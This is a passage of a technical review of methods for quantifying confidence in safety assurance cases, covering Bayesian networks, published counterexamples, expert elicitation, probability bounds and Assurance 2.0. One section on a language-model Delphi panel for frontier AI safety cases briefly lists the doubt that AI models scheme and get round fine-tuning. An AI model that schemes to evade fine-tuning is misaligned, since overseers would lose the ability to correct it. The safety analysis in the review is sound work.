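| 10⁻³ | 10 | 10⁹ |

The expected risk, which is the sum of each frequency multiplied by its severity, is 1,000,000 for the bad system and about 1 for the good one (the study's printed total is 10, but its figures add up to 1.01).

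Both systems have the same four frequencies and the same four severities, so the frequency and severity nodes each have the same distribution for both systems. The network does not record which frequency goes with which severity. Treating frequency and severity as independent amounts to pairing every frequency with every severity, which would give both systems an expected risk of about 250,000.

Neither reply to the Zhao counterexample works here. Changing the safety node's formula would not help, because its inputs would still be the same for both systems. The case is not rare either, because engineers try to make the most severe failures the least frequent, and this kind of dependence arises whenever they succeed.

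Graydon and Holloway suggest working out the risk from each type of failure before combining them. In a network, an analyst could do this by adding a common parent:

```
         Type of failure
           /         \
          v           v
     Frequency     Severity
           \         /
            v       v
             Safety
```

The type of failure has the same place in the graph as a shared cause of doubt, such as a faulty tool, although it is not one itself. Leaving out the arrows meant falsely assuming independence, and the counterexample shows how much that can matter.

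### A failing part and a good average

Denney and colleagues do not publish the weights for their example, an unmanned aircraft with a Pitot probe. Graydon and Holloway recovered them by trial and error, and their version matches the published results to within 0.9 percentage points. In it, confidence in the computation has half the weight, and confidence in the probe and confidence in the argument itself have a quarter each.

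They then supposed that engineers had seen the probe fail more often than the argument allows, and set confidence in its reliability to almost zero.

| Confidence that the claim is acceptable | Low | Medium | High | Very high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the original example | – | 12.5% | 64.0% | 23.3% |
| If the probe fails too often | 5.3% | 59.8% | 34.5% | – |

The system depends on the probe, yet the most probable level of confidence falls only from "high" to "medium". A premise with a quarter of the weight can lower a weighted average by at most 25 percentage points. The appropriateness of the argument's context has only an eighth of the weight, so confidence would fall by about 12.5 points at most even if all the evidence came from a different aircraft.

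Better weights would not solve this. Three premises share the weight, so at least one has a third or less. If that premise failed completely and the other two were certain, confidence would still be two thirds or more. Giving the probe more weight would make a failure elsewhere easier to overlook. If a claim needs all its premises, the analyst has to use a formula in which the failure of any one can reduce confidence to zero, as it can in noisy-AND.

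Graydon and Holloway call this problem masking, because good evidence hides evidence that is missing or adverse. They found it in six methods, only one of which, Denney's, is a network. In another, by Zeng, Lu and Zhong, an assessor has very low confidence that a system meets one of its four safety requirements, but the method still puts 97% of the belief about the system's safety in the "very high" category. Someone might cite that final figure as a reason not to investigate a failed test. Graydon and Holloway do not consider this flaw necessarily fatal if a company does not rely on the figure alone.

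### Methods without a counterexample

Graydon and Holloway report no counterexample to three of the methods, but their study does not show that these methods are sound. Guo's example has no probabilities to reproduce, and they found some of its nodes hard to interpret, such as one that describes the quality of a requirement as "over-high".

Graydon and Holloway reproduced the one probability table that Hobbs and Lloyd provide, but did not know what its claims meant in practice. For example, they could not tell how true "application development information is available" has to be before development can go ahead. Without knowing this, they had no basis for calling any result implausible.

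The third method, by Guiochet and colleagues, has no published worked example that anyone could reproduce, but Graydon and Holloway noticed an inconsistency in its rule for a claim that needs two premises. The table gives zero confidence if both premises are false, but the general formula gives more than zero unless at least one weight is 1.

### Dividing one hazard into many

An analyst can divide one dangerous condition into several hazards or merge several into one, so the number of hazards is partly a matter of choice. That choice should hardly change confidence if the system and the evidence stay the same. Graydon and Holloway report that three methods fail this test, but none of the three uses a Bayesian network.

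Yamamoto's method averages scores from −2 to 2. Suppose engineers have dealt fully with nine of ten hazards, but the responsible engineer thinks they have probably not dealt with the tenth. The system scores 1.85, or "strongly satisfied". If the analyst merges the nine hazards into one, the score falls to 1.25, or "satisfied".

The study's most dramatic result of this kind contains an error. It concerns a method by Ayoub, Chang, Sokolsky and Lee that also takes an average over the hazards. With 21 hazards, one of which has a worthless proof, support for the safety claim is 0.765. When the analyst merges 19 of the sound ones, leaving three hazards in all, the published figure falls to 0.079, and Graydon and Holloway conclude that the method would now reject the argument. But the average of the three remaining scores is

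(0.800 + 0.050 + 0.815) / 3 = 0.555.

The 0.079 figure comes from dividing the same sum by 21. The method is still sensitive to how the analyst draws the hazards, but both versions would pass the test that the study applies elsewhere, so the masking problem is worse than the study suggests.

Cyra and Górski's method has the opposite problem, because it multiplies confidence across hazards instead of averaging it. In one of the study's variants, an assessor is sure that engineers have dealt with four of twenty hazards, has very high confidence about thirteen and high confidence about three. The method gives very low confidence in the system's safety. Graydon and Holloway find this implausible, but whether it is depends on how far the doubts share a cause. With 95% confidence in each of twenty claims, confidence that all of them are true is 36% if the claims are independent, but 95% if one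 shared cause accounts for all the doubt.

### A network that multiplies

Nešić, Nyberg and Gallina (2021), in *A probabilistic model of belief in safety cases*, reply to the study with a new network method and test it on four of the scenarios in which earlier methods failed. They trace the trouble in earlier networks to one kind of table entry, the probability that a conclusion is true when one of its premises is false. Experts can rarely estimate this reliably, and a high value keeps confidence up after a crucial premise has failed. Nešić and colleagues set all such entries to zero. They also add a node for each inference rule, the general principle that connects premises to a conclusion. For an argument that fits its rule, this gives

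P(conclusion) ≥ P(rule is sound) × P(premise 1) × … × P(premise n).

If evidence is missing or contradicts the claim, the argument no longer fits, and they multiply by 0.1.

Their example has two hazards. The inference rules for evidence from reviews, tests and formal verification are sound with probabilities 0.9, 0.95 and 0.99. Four further claims, about tools and staff, each have a probability of 0.99. The product of all seven probabilities is 0.81. They then add 18 hazards identical to the first, all eliminated according to formal verification.

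| Scenario | Lower limit of confidence in safety |
|---|---|
| Two hazards | 0.81 |
| Two hazards, evidence missing for one | 0.08 |
| Twenty hazards | 0.56 |
| Twenty hazards, evidence missing for one | 0.057 |
| Twenty hazards, adverse evidence about one | 0.057 |
| Twenty hazards, little trust in the hazard list | 0.063 |

The remaining scenario varies the quality of the evidence for the added hazards. Nešić and colleagues report 0.6 when nearly all of this evidence is excellent and 0.19 when most of it is good. Multiplying their stated values gives 0.54 and 0.17 instead, but the discrepancy does not affect the comparison.

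The reply solves the masking problem, because any premise can now lower confidence. It also gives a sensible answer to the Zhao counterexample. Nešić and colleagues did not retest the SERENE counterexample, and multiplying premises together would not restore the lost link between frequency and severity.

Their answer on dividing hazards is weaker. They reverse the earlier result, as though the methods had given less confidence with more hazards. They also argue that twenty uncertain hazards should leave more doubt than two, which is reasonable if the hazards are different. But the original test involved dividing the *same* hazards differently. If the 18 additional hazards were only parts of the first two, confidence would fall from 0.81 to 0.56 although nothing about the system had changed.

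This fall is partly a failure to model a shared tool. The formula that Nešić and colleagues print for the last of the added hazards refers to the same claim about the verification tool as the formula for the first hazard. But their result of 0.56 matches a calculation that counts the doubt about the tool again for every added hazard:

0.813 × 0.99¹⁸ × 0.99¹⁸ = 0.566.

One factor of 0.99¹⁸ comes from the 18 additional inference rules and the other from the 18 additional copies of the tool. If the tool were a single node, the result would be 0.68. If all 19 hazards also relied on the same inference rule, as they might if one proof covered them all, that rule would need only one node too, and confidence would stay at 0.81 however many hazards the analyst drew. A network with shared parents could therefore pass a test that this network fails.

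The result that Nešić and colleagues call a lower limit is one only under certain conditions. They treat premises as independent given the evidence because most published arguments do. If the premises are negatively dependent, the true figure could be lower than their result.

They also do not settle how much confidence is enough. Since the product shrinks as a case grows, they suggest that the threshold should depend on the system's complexity, and that companies could derive it from the case for a system already known to be safe. Without a threshold, it is hard to say whether 0.56 is good or bad. Bloomfield and Rushby also claim to avoid the counterexamples with a method that needs no network.

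### Evidence with a shared blind spot

None of the study's counterexamples starts from a shared team, tool or test method. The closest concerns a method by Duan and colleagues that pools separate items of evidence about a claim and is not a network. In it, a proof about a program's source code succeeds but a test of the running program fails, leaving belief and disbelief in the software at 49% each. Someone then inspects the source code and finds nothing wrong, which raises belief to 51% and lowers disbelief to 47%.

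Graydon and Holloway point out that the cause might be a wrong compiler setting, which neither the proof nor the inspection would reveal because it is not visible in the source code. By the method's formula, twenty such inspections would still raise belief to 71%.

A Bayesian network can represent this blind spot:

```
    Source code correct?        Compiler set correctly?
      |        |       \            /
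      v        v        v          v
    Proof  Inspection   Program correct?
                               |
                               v
                             Test
```

In an example with invented numbers, the source code is correct with probability 0.9 and the compiler setting with probability 0.95. Correct source code always passes the proof and passes an inspection 95% of the time. Faulty source code passes the proof 5% of the time and an inspection 40% of the time. A correct program fails the test 2% of the time and a faulty one 80%. After a successful proof and a failed test, confidence in the program is 30%. A clean inspection raises it to 31%, and no number of further inspections could raise it above 32%, because they can remove only doubt about the source code and most of the remaining doubt is about the compiler setting.

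The study therefore gives no direct evidence for or against networks that model shared causes. Ayoub and colleagues had already acknowledged that items of evidence in safety arguments are often dependent, and left the problem to future work. The failures in the study's networks come from particular tables, from averaging and from a missing dependence, and a shared parent would fix only the last. If an analyst added a node for a common tool to Denney's network, the average could still hide the failing probe.

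### Missing evidence

Even without a counterexample, Graydon and Holloway would not want anyone to rely on these methods when deciding whether to put a critical system into service, mainly because hardly anyone has tested the methods. Most of the papers present one example with a plausible result. Some also appeal to theory, as Guo does in arguing that Bayesian networks have a sound mathematical basis. Graydon and Holloway reply that nobody has shown that sound theory makes these methods accurate, though they do not claim that the theory is wrong.

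They propose three kinds of research:

- **Repeatability.** People who apply a method to the same argument should get similar results. This is necessary but not enough, since a method that always reported "medium" would be perfectly repeatable.
- **Insensitivity to harmless differences.** Different engineers will write different acceptable arguments for the same system, and a method should not give very different results for them.
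- **Predictive power.** Systems with more confidence behind them should have fewer accidents and incidents. This would take a large historical record, because accidents are rare and companies usually keep their safety arguments confidential.

The study found only two empirical assessments, and neither was about a network. One was a survey of 21 safety experts who had watched a presentation about a method by Nair and colleagues. Thirteen agreed that the method would make assessments of evidence more accurate, and the other eight neither agreed nor disagreed. Graydon and Holloway doubt that experts can judge a method's accuracy without data on how it performs.

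The other was an experiment by Cyra and Górski with 31 master's students, who attended a two-hour lecture on assurance arguments. The students worked in three groups, each on a different type of argument, and judged conclusions from given assessments of the premises. Cyra and Górski compared these judgements with their method's results and with the answers the students gave when they repeated the task. They measured the root-mean-square difference in steps on the answer scale.

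| Comparison | Typical difference |
|---|---|
| A student's first and repeated assessments | 0.62 to 1.03 steps |
| A student's assessment and the method's result | 0.66 to 1.10 steps |

The gap between the method's results and the students' judgments was only slightly larger than the students' own inconsistency. Graydon and Holloway call this encouraging, but they see two main weaknesses. Cyra and Górski used the same data to adjust the method and to test it, so it may fit these examples better than others. The judgments of a few students on five simple arguments each may also be a poor guide to how professionals judge real arguments.

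People may generally judge such arguments wrongly, in which case a method that matched their judgments would be wrong too. The experiment also provides little evidence about large arguments, such as the one with twenty hazards in which this method combined small doubts into a very large one.

Someone might reply that companies have to judge safety arguments somehow, and an imperfect number is better than none. Graydon and Holloway answer that a number no better than a verbal judgement could be more dangerous, because readers may trust it more. This seems plausible, but they offer no experiment to support it.

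### True, false or uncertain

In *Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic*, Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues (2025) respond to the criticism by replacing numbers with three truth values. Most of them work at DNV, a Norwegian company that certifies ships and industrial systems. They do not judge the merits of the existing methods, but they object that a probability does not show what knowledge it is based on. A confidence of 0.8 could come from years of data or from a guess, and a network would treat both the same way.

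Their method labels each claim "true", "false" or "uncertain". The assessor labels the claims at the bottom of the argument first, using "true" or "false" only if the evidence clearly points one way, its interpretation is uncontroversial, and its source and methods are trustworthy. The assessor may also assume a claim if someone can enforce it, or can detect when it stops being true and respond. Simple rules then determine the labels higher up. For example, a claim that needs several premises is labelled true only if all of them are. If the justification for a step in the argument is false or uncertain, the step's conclusion is uncertain, whatever the labels of its premises.

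In one example, a machine-learning tool finds cracks in images as well as human experts do. The claim to establish is that the tool is as good as an expert who inspects the structure in person. Experts might find more cracks in person than in images, so the claim remains uncertain despite the good test results.

This method would avoid most of the counterexamples. Distrust of the hazard list would make the safety claim uncertain, and a probe known to fail too often would make that claim false. Dividing one well-supported hazard claim into nineteen would change nothing. The method has no way of combining frequency with severity, so it avoids the SERENE problem without solving it.

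The cost is that one small doubt and twenty serious ones can produce the same label. Hafver and colleagues accept this because they think nobody should accept an argument with any remaining uncertainty. In practice, that could be a hard standard for a large case to meet. They mention that an analyst could turn their rule into a probability formula,

P(conclusion) = P(premises) × P(justification) + 0.5 × (1 − P(justification)),

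to see which doubts matter most, but they advise against it because the numbers would look too precise. The formula also has the kind of fault that the counterexamples exposed, since an argument with no valid justification would still give 50% confidence.

Three-valued logic can handle a shared tool if the assessor already suspects it. With two alternative lines of support, the conclusion stays true if one line is uncertain and the other is true. If both rely on the same doubtful gauge, the assessor can mark both as uncertain, and the conclusion becomes uncertain too. But the assessor has to make the connection, because the logic can't infer from a faulty valve that the gauge may be bad, and so cast doubt on the switch, as the network can. Hafver and colleagues have not yet tested the method on a real case.

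## Where the probabilities come from

Someone has to supply every number in a Bayesian network, and several of the failures in the previous section came from those numbers. In the network by Zhao and colleagues, for instance, a worthless hazard list had almost no effect on the output because of two entries in one table. *Examination of Bayesian Belief Network for Safety Assessment of Nuclear Computer-based Systems* (Littlewood, Strigini and colleagues, 1998) points out that medicine has large databases for estimating such entries. Nuclear safety systems have little comparable data, so most of the figures come from expert judgement.

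### How many numbers a table needs

With n yes/no parents, a full table has 2ⁿ entries and noisy-AND needs only n + 1 numbers, so the saving grows quickly.

| Parents | Full table | Noisy-AND |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 32 | 6 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 11 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 21 |

Noisy-AND needs fewer numbers from the expert because it assumes that each false premise multiplies confidence by its own fixed fraction, whatever the state of the other premises. With two premises, the expert supplies three numbers and the formula calculates the fourth. Suppose a plant has two pumps, either of which can cool it alone, and the premises are that pump 1 works and that pump 2 works. Confidence that the plant stays cool is 0.95 if both pumps work and 0.93 if only one does. Noisy-AND then gives 0.93 × 0.93 / 0.95, or about 0.91, even if neither pump works.

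Unlike noisy-AND, a full table can give the claim a low probability when both pumps fail and a high one when only one fails. Noisy-OR would suit the two pumps by themselves. If the claim also needs a correct specification, neither formula fits, and the analyst has to add a node for "at least one pump works".

### One expert and 216 numbers

The largest table in the nuclear network described earlier is for the node representing the performance of the design process. This node has three possible values and five parents. Three of the parents have three values each and the other two have two, which makes 3³ × 2² = 108 combinations of parent values. Each combination needs two probabilities, since the third follows from the other two, so the table needs 216 numbers.

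Littlewood and colleagues thought that filling in so many numbers case by case would confuse the expert, so they first had the expert rank the parents by influence: the quality of the requirements, the designers' past competence, the complexity of the problem, the adequacy of resources and the benefit from design guidelines. The expert then assumed the best values for the last two and filled in 54 numbers for the 27 combinations of the other three, comparing a few columns at a time to keep the trends right.

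The team settled on verbal rules for the two remaining parents. For example, a shortage of resources matters more when the problem is harder, and neither resources nor guidelines make any difference if the designers have low competence. The team turned these rules into fractions. With average designers and a complex problem, inadequate resources move 40% of the probability on "OK" and "good" to "unsatisfactory". Probabilities of 10%, 30% and 60% for "unsatisfactory", "OK" and "good" would become 46%, 18% and 36%. Nine of the fractions are above zero, so the whole table can be calculated from 63 numbers.

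The verbal rules leave a lot undecided. Littlewood and colleagues moved the probability towards "unsatisfactory", a choice they call "somewhat arbitrary". They could have shared the probability taken from "good" between the other two values in their existing proportions, which would fit the rules just as well. If "good" fell to 36% as before, "unsatisfactory" would then rise to only 16% instead of 46%. The published fractions also depart from the rules in one place. Resources should matter more than guidelines, but both have a fraction of 10% when the designers are average and the problem is simple.

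After completing the tables, the researchers looked for consequences an expert might not expect. They tried 15 combinations of evidence, ordered roughly from least to most favourable, and plotted the probability of each value for the adequacy of the specification. The probability of the worst value, "awful", should have fallen steadily, but it rose from 15% to 46% when the manufacturer's verification improved from "unsatisfactory" to "good" and the designers' number of past licensed systems increased from zero to one.

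Littlewood and colleagues expect an expert who sees a spike like this to recheck the probability tables, then either correct an error or accept the spike as an unforeseen consequence of genuine beliefs. They do not report which happened here. The definitions of the values may partly explain the spike. "Awful" means that the specification clearly has unresolved problems, and "unsatisfactory" means that it may have problems that are hard to identify. The combined probability of these two values fell only slightly, from 99.8% to 99.5%, so the better evidence mainly moved probability from one bad value to the other.

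Another set of observations made the network *certain* that the requirements were poor, although only two of the four reports on them were superficial and the other two were of average quality. The researchers trace this to zeros in the first version of the tables. Once the network gives something zero probability, no later evidence can raise it.

The revisions they report are modest. Later stages often made the expert reconsider earlier ones, and completing the large table led to minor changes in other tables. They describe the result as a first, unvalidated version. They also doubt that the expert held such precise beliefs before the method required them, and assume that the expert would be undecided between each set of numbers and many similar sets.

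### When to trust an expert

Strigini (2004), in *Formalism and judgement in assurance cases*, argues that assurance cases need expert judgement but treat it with too little caution. Psychologists have documented many errors in people's judgements of probability, even among those trained in the subject. Some groups of experts do well, but nobody can assume in advance that a particular expert will. Strigini would therefore like a case to include an argument for trusting its experts, for instance that they have enough relevant experience and have judged accurately in similar circumstances. He doubts that many cases could pass this test. Passing is especially hard for very reliable systems, because an expert who predicts fewer than one failure in 1,000 demands may never find out whether the prediction was right.

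Strigini reports that people judge probabilities much better when they can count events, so an analyst might ask how many of 100 similar projects would have a serious error in the specification, rather than how probable such an error is.

In Strigini's experience, small Bayesian networks help people clarify and correct their arguments. He lists three problems that better mathematics would not solve: people misunderstand what a graph means, build models too complex to check, and let results they know are untrustworthy influence decisions. He also warns that an analyst who divides a model into parts may use a shared quantity in subtly different ways in each part. This warning applies to variables that represent a shared contractor or tool.

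### What practitioners use

For *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024), Diemert, Shortt and Weber interviewed 19 people who had worked on real assurance cases. The participants averaged 16 years in systems assurance and came from industries such as automotive, defence and rail. One interviewer asked everyone the same questions, with follow-ups. Two analysts labelled the transcripts independently, then discussed their disagreements.

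| Way of gaining confidence | Participants who had used it |
|---|---|
| Review by colleagues or independent reviewers | 19 |
| Searching for doubts that could defeat the argument | 12 |
| Checklists | 9 |
| Numerical methods, on a real system | 2 |

In interviews by Diemert and colleagues, 13 participants viewed numerical methods negatively and one viewed them positively. Of the 13 critics, 11 knew of such methods but had never applied them to a real system. Of the two participants who had applied them, one was positive and the other's opinion was unclear. The interviews are therefore better evidence of these methods' reputation than of their performance. The researchers recruited participants through their own professional networks, so the proportions may not hold for practitioners in general.

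Many of the criticisms concern the inputs. One participant said that people may understand their processes very well but be unable to express that understanding as a number. Another asked whom to trust when two assessors enter totally different figures. Supplying the numbers also takes effort, since Hobbs and Lloyd's method needs two for each node, or about 1,000 for an industrial case with 500 nodes. Participants also worried that they did not know whether an output of 0.82 or 0.87 would be enough to put a system into service.

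The one supporter found it useful to start with an arbitrary probability and ask experts to react to it. This is easier than asking them for a figure without a starting point, but Strigini warns that an initial opinion can act as an anchor, so that people revise it too little when they learn more. An analyst could check for this by giving different experts different starting figures.

*Confidence in Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Diemert, 2026) has since proposed a method that replaces exact inputs with phrases such as "very high belief". The analyst attaches these phrases to claims and writes rules for combining them in Certus, a small formal language. The dissertation evaluates the method through a case study and several analyses, including a sensitivity analysis. The phrases avoid false precision, but two assessors can still disagree about whether belief in a claim is high or very high.

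### Experts who make the same mistake

A common response to disagreement is to ask several experts and average their answers. Averaging reduces errors that differ from one expert to the next, since overestimates and underestimates tend to cancel out, but it does not reduce an error that all the experts share. The 12 experts in the exercise by Bloomfield and colleagues, for example, all saw the same 20-minute presentation. If it had left out an important weakness in the system, all of them could have been too optimistic.

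Suppose that each expert's error has variance σ² and that the errors of any two experts have correlation ρ. The variance of the average of n experts is then

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

Adding experts shrinks the second term but leaves the first unchanged. The panel is as accurate as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent experts.

| Correlation between errors | 12 experts are worth | 50 experts are worth | Limit for any number |
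|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 50 | none |
| 0.2 | 3.8 | 4.6 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

How closely experts agree does not show how correlated their errors are. Experts with the same training may give nearly identical answers that are all wrong in the same direction. Discussion can correct misunderstandings and spread useful information, but it also makes the answers more alike, so closer agreement afterwards is weak evidence of accuracy. Like two tests that use the same gauge, experts can share a source of error. An analyst could represent their common training or information as a parent of all their judgements.

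### A panel of language models

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* replaces human experts with language models in a version of the Delphi method, in which panellists revise their estimates after seeing a summary of everyone's answers. The panel consists of 50 copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. A prompt gives each copy one of 40 roles, such as macroeconomist or regulatory policy analyst, and an event whose probability it must estimate. If the standard deviation of the answers is below 10 percentage points, the process stops. Otherwise each copy receives a summary of the round and answers again, for up to five rounds. The final figure is an average that gives more weight to copies whose answers varied less between rounds, although consistent answers can still be wrong.

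The researchers validated the panel on 100 yes/no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus whose answers were already known. The questions appeared after 1 December 2023, and the model's training data ended in October 2023. The panel's probabilities were less extreme than those of the Metaculus forecasters and better calibrated, meaning that they more closely matched how often events happened. The panel also tended to be wrong more often on questions where the copies disagreed more, though the evidence for this was borderline (p = 0.053).

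Some of the human forecasts dated from more than six months after the model's training data ended. The researchers note that this put the panel at a disadvantage, which makes its better score surprising enough that the test should be repeated on more questions. Calibration is also an incomplete measure. If 40% of the events happened, a panel that answered 40% to every question would be perfectly calibrated but would not distinguish the events that happened from those that didn't.

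The researchers then asked the panel about eight doubts that could undermine an argument that an AI model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Seven received probabilities between 62% and 73%. The eighth, that models scheme and get round fine-tuning, received 19%. Over ten runs of the whole procedure, the standard deviation of each doubt's probability was between 4 and 7 percentage points. The researchers present this consistency as an advantage, and it does make the procedure easier for others to reproduce, but a biased procedure could also produce similar results each time.

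Fifty copies of one model may not count as several experts, because they have the same parameters and training data and so probably share many of the same gaps. The roles add some variety. So does a high "temperature", a setting that makes a model's answers more random, but averaging the answers largely removes that randomness. If the copies' errors had a correlation of 0.8, the 50 copies would be worth about 1.2 independent experts. The validation does not reveal the correlation, because it compared the whole panel with Metaculus forecasters, not with a single copy or a panel of different models. Comparing the copies' answers with the known outcomes of the 100 questions could help to estimate it, by showing how often the copies were wrong in the same direction. A newer model might forecast better, but the errors of its copies could also be correlated.

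A network would also need information about how the doubts relate to one another. The panel gave 66% to the doubt that evaluators may bias the tasks under pressure and 68% to the doubt that aggregated scores miss real capabilities. These figures are compatible with any probability from 34% to 66% that both doubts are justified.

### Testing whether the decision is stable

Experts rarely agree on the exact value of an input, but their disagreement matters only if it could change the decision. Littlewood and colleagues distinguish conclusions that hold for every plausible set of numbers from those that hold for only some. This suggests a test in which an analyst varies each input across the range of the experts' answers while holding the others fixed. The decision is unstable if any of these variations changes it.

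Littlewood and colleagues varied one fraction in their large table, which the expert had set at 0.2. It represents the effect of inadequate resources when the designers are good and the problem is moderately complex. In their published figures for one set of observations, raising the fraction from 0 to 1 raises the probability of an unsatisfactory design process only from 26% to 35%. The most probable value changes from "good" to "unsatisfactory" only when the fraction exceeds 0.94. For those observations, there would be little point in asking the expert for a more exact figure.

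The earlier example in which a program passes two tests by the same method gives a different result. Its central inputs give 90.7% confidence that the program is correct. Suppose a company will use the program if confidence is at least 85%, and its experts' answers cover the ranges below (all invented).

| Input | Central value | Experts' range | Confidence over that range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program is correct, before testing | 0.50 | 0.30 to 0.70 | 80.7% to 95.8% |
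| Test method is sound | 0.90 | 0.70 to 0.97 | 76.8% to 96.8% |
| Correct program passes, sound method | 0.95 | 0.90 to 0.99 | 89.9% to 91.3% |
| Faulty program passes, sound method | 0.05 | 0.02 to 0.10 | 90.1% to 90.9% |
| Any program passes, unsound method | 0.95 | 0.80 to 1.00 | 89.9% to 93.0% |

Either of the first two inputs can reverse the decision. Confidence falls below 85% if the probability that the method is sound is less than about 0.83, or if initial confidence in the program is less than about 0.37. The other three inputs have little effect, so the company should spend its time on the method and on the reasons for its initial confidence.

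As in the railway example, smaller changes can matter in combination. Lowering initial confidence to 0.42 leaves the result at 87.6%, and lowering the probability that the method is sound to 0.86 leaves it at 87.5%. Lowering both gives 83.6%, which reverses the decision. The analyst should therefore also vary the influential inputs together, especially if the same experts supplied them and could have been too optimistic about both.

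If each test used a separate method and the inputs stayed the same, confidence would start at 97.9%. No single row of the table would then lower it below 89.8%, even if the probability of being sound fell to 0.70 for both methods. In this example, the decision is much more sensitive to doubt about a method when both tests depend on it.

The sensitivity test is only as reliable as the experts' ranges. Suppose all the experts had helped to design the test method and put the probability that the method is sound between 0.85 and 0.95. Confidence would not fall below 86.8% anywhere in that range, so this input would appear to have little effect. If the evidence justified only 0.70, the sensitivity test would not reveal the problem, because no expert had suggested a figure that low.

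## Calculating confidence without modelling the shared cause

A network that models a shared cause needs probabilities that experts may be unable to supply, such as the probability that a test method is sound. An assessor can avoid those questions by using only one number per claim, the confidence that it is true. Each of the four software modules that one compiler translated is correct with probability 0.942, so an assessor who assumes nothing about dependence can put the confidence that all four are correct between 0.768 and 0.942.

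### The product and the sum of doubts

If several claims are independent, learning that some are true does not change confidence in the others. Each factor in the chain rule is then simply the confidence in one claim, and the result is the product rule:

P(all true) = c₁ × c₂ × … × cₙ,

where c is confidence in each claim. For the modules, this gives 0.942⁴ = 0.787.

The sum of doubts starts from the probability that at least one claim is false. Picture 1,000 equally likely possibilities, with each module faulty in 58 of them. The four doubts add up to 232. If two modules are faulty in the same possibility, the sum counts it twice, so the total can overstate the number of possibilities with a fault but never understate it. At least 768 must have no fault. In general,

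P(all true) ≥ 1 − (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ),

where d is doubt about each claim. If the doubts add up to more than 1, the bound is 0.

This derivation does not assume independence. The bound is exact when no two claims can be false together. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* lists independence as an assumption of both calculations, but only the product requires it.

The two results are close when the doubts are small. For two claims,

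(1 − d₁)(1 − d₂) = 1 − d₁ − d₂ + d₁d₂,

so the product is higher by d₁d₂, which is the probability that two independent claims are both false.

### The full range

Confidence that all the claims are true also has an upper limit, because it cannot exceed confidence in the weakest claim. The modules would reach this limit if all four were faulty in the same 58 possibilities, which would leave 942 without a fault. The two limits together are the Fréchet bounds, named after the mathematician Maurice Fréchet:

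max(0, 1 − the sum of the doubts) ≤ P(all true) ≤ the lowest confidence in any claim.

Some pattern of dependence produces each end of this range, so nobody can narrow it without more information.

| Calculation | Four modules | Twenty modules |
|---|---|---|
| Lower bound (sum of doubts) | 0.768 | 0 |
| Product | 0.787 | 0.30 |
| Network with the compiler as a node | 0.843 | 0.60 |
| Upper bound (weakest claim) | 0.942 | 0.942 |

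With twenty modules, the range is too wide to be much use. Knowing the direction of the dependence helps a little. A better compiler can only make each module more likely to be correct, so Esary and colleagues' inequality applies, and the product becomes the lower bound. The range for four modules is then 0.787 to 0.942, and the assessor does not need to estimate how likely a compiler fault is.

The upper bound applies to the subclaims, and it carries over to the parent claim only if the parent cannot be true without all of them.

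Similar bounds exist for an argument that needs only one of its parts to be true. Confidence that at least one is true is at least the confidence in the strongest part and at most the sum of all the confidences, capped at 100%. For two parts at 90% each, it is between 90% and 100%, and it is 99% if the parts are independent.

### Assurance 2.0

*Assurance 2.0* (2020), a manifesto by Bloomfield and Rushby, describes a way of building assurance cases in which numbers are secondary. Authors build the argument from a few standard types of step. Most of these are deductive, meaning that a parent claim must be true if everything beneath it is. Reviewers then look for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt some part of the argument. The aim is an argument so well supported that no credible new information would change the verdict. Assessors calculate confidence only after they have judged the argument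 sound.

Their first method used the product and the sum of doubts. According to *Confidence Measures*, a set of slides on that method, doubt about the top claim is normally the sum of the doubts about all the evidence. Assessors were to use the result to track the weak and strong parts of an argument and to compare arguments, but not to make the overall decision.

Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend either calculation for general use. In both, confidence falls with every level of the argument, so confidence in the top claim is always very low. A more thorough case can score worse because it has more claims. Both calculations also largely ignore the reasons for dividing a claim in a particular way. Bloomfield and Rushby still suggest using them as a supplement, since a low result can show where to look more closely.

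### A formula for each kind of step

The replacement appeared in December 2025, and Bloomfield and Rushby released a revised edition in March 2026. Assessors work upwards from the evidence, choosing a formula at each step according to how the subclaims support the parent claim.

At the lowest level of the argument, the method separates what someone measured (the measured claim) from what the measurement is supposed to show (the useful claim). For example, the measured claim might be that tests reached a specified level of coverage, and the useful claim might be that the software contains no unreachable code. Experts estimate the probability of the useful claim given the measured one.

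Each step can have a sideclaim, which states the conditions under which the step is valid. In this example, the sideclaim might be that engineers measured coverage on the code that actually runs. Assessors multiply their confidence in the subclaim by their confidence in the sideclaim and, if the inference is uncertain, by their confidence in the inference. With 0.8 for the subclaim, 0.9 for the sideclaim and 0.95 for the inference, confidence in the parent claim is 0.684.

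When a step has several subclaims, the formula depends on how far the subclaims rule out different ways the parent claim could be false. The table shows Bloomfield and Rushby's formulas and their results for three subclaims with confidences of 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80.

| How the subclaims support the parent | Formula | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| All are necessary, dependence unknown | Sum of doubts | 0.550 |
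| All are necessary and independent | Product | 0.612 |
| Cumulative: each builds on the ones before | Chain rule, with 0.89 and 0.95 for the later steps | 0.761 |
| Partitioned: each covers a separate share of the risk | Average, equal shares | 0.850 |
| Partitioned, with shares of 50%, 30% and 20% | Weighted average | 0.865 |
| Containment: one covers everything the others do | Highest confidence | 0.900 |
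| Diverse: independent lines of support | 1 − the product of the doubts | 0.997 |

The same three judgements give anywhere from 0.3% to 45% doubt, depending on the formula used to combine them. The choice of formula can matter far more than the exact inputs, and an assessor who overlooks a shared cause may choose the wrong one. When the dependence is unknown, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest trying several formulas and investigating further if the results differ significantly.

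Their example of diverse support combines tests, which give 95% confidence, with automated analysis of the source code, which gives 90%. Multiplying the doubts of 5% and 10% leaves a doubt of 0.5%, so confidence is 99.5%. A sideclaim states that the two lines of evidence are diverse and independent enough, and an assessor who suspected that both relied on a common tool would record the suspicion there. With 90% confidence in the sideclaim, the result falls to 89.5%.

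That is lower than the 95% from the tests alone. The multiplication assigns the parent claim zero confidence if the two lines are dependent, although the tests would normally still support it. If the tests still gave 95% in those cases, confidence would be 0.9 × 0.995 + 0.1 × 0.95, or about 99%. The published calculation is conservative, but it could lead a company to think that a second line of evidence had weakened its case when the problem was in the formula.

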